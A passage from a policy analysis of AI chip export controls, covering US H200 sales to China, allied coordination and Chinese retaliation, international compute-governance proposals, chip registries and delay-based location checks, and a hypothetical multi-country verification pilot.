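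Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that export controls should change as technology does, and that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Huang had argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. This reasoning has some merit, because developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them. The H200 was also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by late 2026.

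Critics think the Trump administration gave away too much. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), says BIS can't easily verify how a competitor uses the chips.

Far fewer chips reached China than either side expected, mainly because Beijing limited imports. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but in November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were still held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so importing those chips would have more than doubled the AI computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has lawfully imported since 2020.

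On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue.

Japanese and Dutch firms gave up business so that China would have fewer advanced chips, but the United States then approved the sale of finished chips to China and took a share of the revenue. This gives allies reason to question their own restrictions. Park (2026) says in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the dispute within the administration over the H20 made American efforts to restrict China less credible. Chatham House adds that countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan their industries around a policy that keeps changing.

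### Controls as something to trade

Other controls besides those on the H20 also became part of trade talks. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, as part of a truce in which China suspended its new rare-earth controls. Washington and Beijing also negotiated the H200 licences, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

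The administration had a practical reason to bargain, because American factories needed the rare earths and China would make concessions to have some controls removed. But an ally can't tell in advance which controls the United States would trade. If Japan restricts a chemical at the United States' request and the United States later reaches its own deal with China, Japanese firms may have lost customers for nothing.

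The administration has also considered using chip licences to get investment from friendly countries. A draft BIS rule, reported in the press in March 2026, would have covered exports worldwide and set terms by order size, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would have gone through a quick review. Buyers placing larger orders would have needed approval before applying for a licence and might have had to accept visits by American inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give security assurances.

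The Commerce Department said it wanted to promote "secure exports of the American tech stack" and was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent licences for the UAE required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The article overstates the burden when it concludes that similar terms would double the price of chips for other countries, because an investor gets an asset in return. But a company without that much spare capital could not accept the terms, even if the investment were a good one.

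The draft did not exempt the 18 allies and partners that the Diffusion Rule had favoured. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that the government meant to use the licences "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position. The administration withdrew it on 13 March, but allied governments now know that some American officials wanted it.

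Members have other reasons to worry about depending on the United States, such as the June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Any response is likely to be gradual. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier would drift away from American technology rather than rebel, partly by using open models that no government can withdraw.

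The easiest way for a member to leave an informal coalition is to let its controls weaken without announcing it. It can take longer to update its control list, approve more licences or investigate fewer resellers. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has publicly withdrawn its 2023 controls, and the Dutch government's stated objections to the MATCH Act concern sovereignty and harm to ASML, not American sales of the H200. Those sales may therefore have damaged trust without yet causing a member to leave.

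### Pressure from China

China can make membership more expensive. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods for military purposes, a category that includes some rare earths. Chinese exporters then said the restrictions were also affecting civilian industry, and officials stopped reviewing licence applications for Japan, according to Mint's *China deprives Japan of rare-earths supply, escalating dispute*. Nomura Research Institute estimated that the restrictions could cost Japan about $17 billion if they lasted a year.

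China imposed the ban because Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and might therefore justify a military response. That reason had nothing to do with chips, but within hours of the ban China also opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking material.

Japan got little visible help. South Korea's president was on a state visit to China when Beijing announced the measures, and Mint's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump by Escalating Trade Battle* interprets the timing as an attempt to divide Japan from South Korea. American officials affirmed "close coordination" with Tokyo, but Trump was trying to preserve his truce with Beijing. Takaichi refused to retract her remarks, so China had not got what it wanted. Other members could still see that a country under Chinese pressure might have to withstand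 it alone.

China has used similar measures against the United States and Europe:

- In June 2026 it restricted exports to ten American firms, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, after the Pentagon blacklisted Chinese companies. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, describes this as a tit-for-tat move.
- In July it cut off 14 organisations in eight EU countries from Chinese dual-use goods, the day after the EU had sanctioned 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia. People outside China may not pass Chinese-made dual-use goods to them either, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

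China matched the number of European targets, which suggests it wanted to deter further sanctions without starting a wider trade war. None of these measures punished a government for adopting AI chip controls, so they are only indirect evidence of what a new member would face. China did promise unspecified countermeasures after BIS restricted remote access in November.

The United States has been more responsive to Chinese pressure than Japan was. Mint notes that Trump retreated in his trade war after China cut off rare earths in 2025. A member with its own supply of rare earths would be harder to threaten, and coalition members could reduce the risk by sharing stockpiles or agreeing to help any member China targeted.

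### Ways to hold a group together

The leading state can threaten its partners, reward them, or do some of both.

| Method | What a member gains or avoids | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion through the foreign direct product rule | Avoids direct American control of its firms' sales | MATCH Act, not yet law | Firms have a reason to remove American parts, and governments resent it |
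| Exemptions for aligned states | Keeps control of its own licensing | Equipment rules of December 2024 | Washington can revoke them, and firms still lose sales |
| Compensation | Gets money, lower tariffs or new business | Better market access for Taiwan in its US trade deal | Losses are hard to measure, and someone has to pay |
| Guaranteed access | Can count on getting chips or models | No firm guarantee yet | The supplier's government can break its promise |

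Compulsion can stop backfill quickly, since a firm that depends on American parts can't easily ignore an American rule, but it works less well on governments. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, warns that forcing allies to follow American rules abroad caused crises in the alliance. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected similarly to the MATCH Act, saying allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed (Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*). He also claimed that European controls do not leak, which is harder to accept while European firms can service advanced Chinese factories.

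The MATCH Act might make an American promise to keep controls on chipmaking equipment more believable. ChinaTalk points out that the bill would write existing equipment controls into law, so a future president could not drop them alone. Allies would then have less reason to fear that their firms would lose Chinese customers to American toolmakers. The bill would not provide the same assurance about finished chips such as the H200.

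South Korea's experience suggests that pressure can work when it comes with relief. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a US policy group, credits unilateral American measures with pushing South Korea to cooperate on export controls. But the United States also gave Korean factories in China waivers that spared the Korean economy a serious shock, and without them South Korea might not have cooperated.

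Park argues that the United States should acknowledge the uneven costs of the controls and offset them. This could be expensive. In the invented example, suppose firm B earns $20 million on each machine. Its original 25 sales earned it $500 million a year, but after A's ban it could earn $1.1 billion from 55 sales. A payment of $500 million would replace B's original earnings but leave it $600 million worse off than if it stayed out. B's government might accept less because it also values the security benefit, or because B can sell some of the machines elsewhere.

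ASML would have trouble proving a large loss at present because it expects record demand, and some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. A fair scheme would have to compensate firms for sales they could not replace, and firms would have an incentive to exaggerate those. SK Hynix's position is easier to assess because its factory is in one place and its capacity is known.

Coalition members can be compensated with policy concessions as well as cash. CNAS (2026) proposes that the United States offer South Korea certainty about tariffs and a fast track for export licences. Both would cost American taxpayers little. However, tariff relief is worth less to an ally that expects another tariff within a few months.

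Guaranteed access has the same problem. It could be the most attractive offer for a country that makes no chipmaking tools and mainly wants to use AI, because the country would get something it needs in return for policing its resellers. Such a country would want written terms that require notice before any change and limit Washington's power to add conditions later. But those terms would restrict the United States, and American governments have so far preferred to keep their discretion.

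## How could a small group test new controls?

Governments could test new controls on a small scale before asking companies and allies to bear the full cost. Most published proposals are much larger in scale, but they show what a trial might lead to and which duties states could take on without a treaty.

### Three proposals for a larger agreement

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international AI agency would decide which states regulated advanced AI well enough to import large quantities of the best chips. Belfield thinks the agreement needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the main suppliers are, as active members at first. Stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years, so the threat of cutting off supplies would remain effective.

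In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that members regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. An international body would write common standards, and each member would apply them through its own law. O'Keefe suggests the group could start as a modern version of CoCom, with procedures to restrain its most powerful members.

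The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

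| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core members | Chip-producing allies | US and democratic allies, open to most states | US and China, then as many states as possible |
| Main duties | Regulate advanced AI, track chips | Regulate, share benefits, deny non-members | Limit training and some research, monitor chips |
| Incentive | Access to chips | Chips, models, computing capacity or money | Avoiding a catastrophe, access to AI for permitted uses |
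| Verification | Registry, audits, an international agency | Inspections and peer review | Inspectors at data centres, intelligence, whistleblowers |

These proposals have different aims, which affects who has to join. A group that wants to keep a rival behind needs the countries that make what the rival can't. It doesn't need the rival's consent, and it can leave its own developers unrestricted. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes such a "strategy of control", in which a small club of US allies keeps the most advanced AI from everyone else.

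A group that wants to limit dangerous development everywhere needs to include the countries where it is happening, above all the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The aim of limiting development everywhere can also conflict with the aim of holding China back, since China is unlikely to accept inspections if it thinks they serve the second aim.

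Without a treaty, chip-producing states could still carry out some of the duties in Scher and colleagues' draft. They could record every new chip, refuse to supply unmonitored sites and inspect data centres at home. But they could not find the chips already in China, limit training there or check whether Chinese researchers were obeying a research ban.

### Registries and inspections

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location, and is updated with every sale or move. Belfield suggests starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would cover most leading chips when they are made, but miss much of the supply chain through which smugglers get them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how server makers and a few large distributors pass chips on to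 many small resellers around the world.

A registry gives inspectors a record to compare with what they find, but labels alone are weak evidence. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. A better check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret key stored inside it.

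Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The owner of a randomly chosen chip would have to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to smuggle it back from China. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 chips), so a few return requests should not disrupt them much.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

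The timing of a chip's replies can show roughly where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. Therefore:

maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

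Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and probably within 400, because light travels more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum. The chip is not in China, because a reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. But it could have moved to Singapore, which is about 300 kilometres away.

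A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy or the operator may have added a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a related method on rented chips. It placed a B200 within 79 kilometres but an older V100 only within 298, because the V100's nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Sites near a Chinese border need very close landmarks. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometres from China, so the reply would have to arrive within a millisecond.

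A smuggler with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it on a computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. To prevent this, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify each chip by its physical characteristics. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

Delay checks also don't work on chips in transit or in storage, so they would have missed the boxes that an American official saw at Megaspeed's data centre in 2024. The checks don't show who is using a chip remotely, either.

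The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 chip.

### Checking customers together

If data centre operators in several countries asked customers the same questions about ownership, purpose and resale, governments could add up how much computing power each customer rents from all of them. Independent auditors could then compare each customer's answers with the computing power that customer received.

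Governments could share denial notices to warn one another when they refuse a customer. Members of the Australia Group already do this, and they consult the member that refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. Without such notices, a company that Japan refuses could apply in Britain the next week, and British officials might not know about the refusal.

Under mutual recognition, a licence from one member would be valid in another. The EU has this arrangement internally. Mutual recognition saves companies time, but it would also make a coalition only as strict as its most lenient licensing office. In a trial, members could start by recognising each other's customer checks while each government kept control of its own licences.

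### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's scheme

The United States is close to requiring some of these tools. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The June version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. Companies might use on-site audits, formal statements that all chips are accounted for, or delay-based checks. The department could also record each exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a national registry.

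According to Eastland, the act had changed little by early December, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill that was due to include it.

In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

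Nvidia's actions since then partly support his view. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to join its Fleet Intelligence system to get official partner status, which brings better access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). At the end of the month, it announced that all neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States would have to use the system. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not said what happens to companies that don't comply.

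Nvidia is already running a large trial of location tracking on its own customers, but it has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Governments would learn more from a trial with published measures and an outside evaluator.

### A possible pilot

The following design is hypothetical, and its numerical limits are starting points for negotiation. The members would be the United States, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. All four signed the San Francisco Declaration, and one of its proposed working groups could host the pilot. Singapore matters most because the United States considers it a likely route for diversion. Including Japan and the United Kingdom would show how the checks work where the risk is lower.

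The pilot would cover 24 neocloud data centres, six in each country, each renting out at least 1,000 controlled chips. It would last 18 months and then expire unless the members renewed it.

1. **Months 1 to 6:** Every site registers its chips, and auditors check the records in person. Governments also record current refusals, licensing times, compliance costs and chip imports in neighbouring countries. This is the baseline.
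2. **Months 7 to 12:** Half the sites, chosen at random, begin daily location checks, common customer checks and shared denial notices. The other half continue as before, for comparison.
3. **Months 13 to 18:** All the sites use the new checks.

Customers who rented more than 3 million aggregate TPP (about 190 H100s) across the pilot would need the full check. This limit is a quarter of the American licensing threshold, so officials could notice a company splitting its orders between providers. A missed location check would lead first to a video inspection and then, if necessary, to a visit.

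Auditors would also physically check 60 randomly chosen chips at each site. If 5 per cent of a site's chips were missing, the chance of finding at least one missing chip would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent.

If the auditors found nothing missing, the controls could have deterred smugglers, no smugglers may have been active at those sites, or the checks could have missed them. The pilot should therefore include planted violations. Testers, with the agreement of a few senior managers, would secretly move chips between approved sites or pose as customers with a hidden Chinese owner. If the system caught 32 of 40 planted cases, its detection rate for such cases would be about 80 per cent, with a plausible range of 65 to 90 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for real smuggling, which is the main weakness of current diversion estimates.

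| Measure | How to count it | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion found | Confirmed missing chips, and share of planted cases caught | At least 80% of planted cases caught | Under 50% caught |
| False refusals | Share of legitimate customers refused or delayed by over 30 days, as judged by an independent reviewer | Under 2% | Over 5% |
| Compliance cost | Software, staff and audits per chip per year | Under $150 | Over $300 |
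| Displacement | Share of refused demand that reappears in non-member countries | Under a third | Over two-thirds |

The cost limits are roughly 0.5 and 1 per cent of the 2025 price of an H100. Members would widen the pilot only if it met all four targets, and would stop it if any measure stayed past its stopping limit for two consecutive quarters. If the results fell in between, members could revise the rules and extend the pilot once, for six months.

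Displacement would be the hardest to measure, because refused customers have reasons to hide where they go next and some might use Chinese chips instead. Officials could trace some of them through sales records, and compare chip imports in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia with the baseline. Malaysia would be the most useful country to add next, because much of the region's rented capacity is there.

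### Which parts need new law?

The United States could start in Singapore under existing rules, because American chips going there now generally need a licence and BIS can attach conditions. It could offer participating sites a licence decision within 30 days. Most buyers in Japan and Britain don't need a licence, so BIS can't require the checks there unless the Chip Security Act passes. Until then, sites in those countries would have to volunteer or accept the checks in their contracts with Nvidia. BIS could encourage them by accepting participation as evidence that a seller had checked a data centre's customers.

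American sites would have to volunteer too, because the June text of the Chip Security Act does not apply to chips inside the United States.

Governments can already exchange general warnings, but some members would probably need new legal powers and confidentiality agreements to share customers' names and rental records. Japan and Britain would also need new law to forbid a data centre from serving a Chinese company for ordinary commercial purposes, because their controls on services mainly concern weapons. Singapore would need new law to punish a breach of the American conditions as an offence in itself. Mutual recognition of licences would require legislation in most countries, which is another reason to leave it out of the pilot.

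### Objections to the pilot

Developing countries may see the scheme as another way for rich countries to decide who gets AI. Belfield acknowledges that critics have made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. O'Keefe's answer is to let poorer members help design the benefits they receive, which might include subsidised models or money. That is reasonable for a permanent agreement, but a small pilot would have little to share. It could at least publish its entry conditions and let any country that met them apply. Better tracking might also help these countries get chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that it could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries.

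Large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. The June text might widen this advantage, because it lets US-headquartered companies prove compliance with formal statements, while most foreign companies would first need the government to judge them reliable. Nvidia could also learn a lot about its customers from a system it runs itself. A pilot should therefore report costs by company size, include AMD chips, and use landmark servers that no chip designer controls.

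China may treat tracking as a hostile act. In July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require them. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would make advanced chips check for a valid licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Members of a pilot could reduce suspicion by banning remote shutdown outright and publishing the tracking software's code.

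The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that a tracking mechanism could create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. A registry would also be valuable to thieves and competitors, since it would show who has how many chips and where. Each government could keep its own registry and answer only narrow questions from the others, such as whether it had already registered a particular serial number. Customer totals are harder to protect, because officials have to know which accounts belong to the same company. If members can't agree on how to secure that information, they should run the pilot without it, even though they will miss customers who split their orders.

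### From a club to a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later international agreement could use. A pilot would give negotiators data on errors and costs, and give inspectors experience. O'Keefe points out that nuclear inspection took decades to develop, so an early start could save time.

A system that catches smugglers may not be good enough for a treaty with China. A government has far more resources than smugglers to tamper with chips, and it controls access to the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger option, a sealed enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. It estimates that developing the enclosure would take one to two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year.

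A club could also make a treaty politically harder to reach. Its members may come to value their lead over China more than an agreement that would restrict their own developers, and China may conclude that verification is just a way to enforce export controls. Belfield replies that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which current controls don't. That offer will matter less to China as it makes more of its own chips.

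The pilot is more likely to lead to a treaty with China if the club's members accept the checks themselves. If American data centres report their chips and admit foreign auditors under the same rules as Singaporean ones, the United States can later ask China to do what the United States already does. If the checks apply only to other countries, the pilot may improve the technology but make a treaty less likely.
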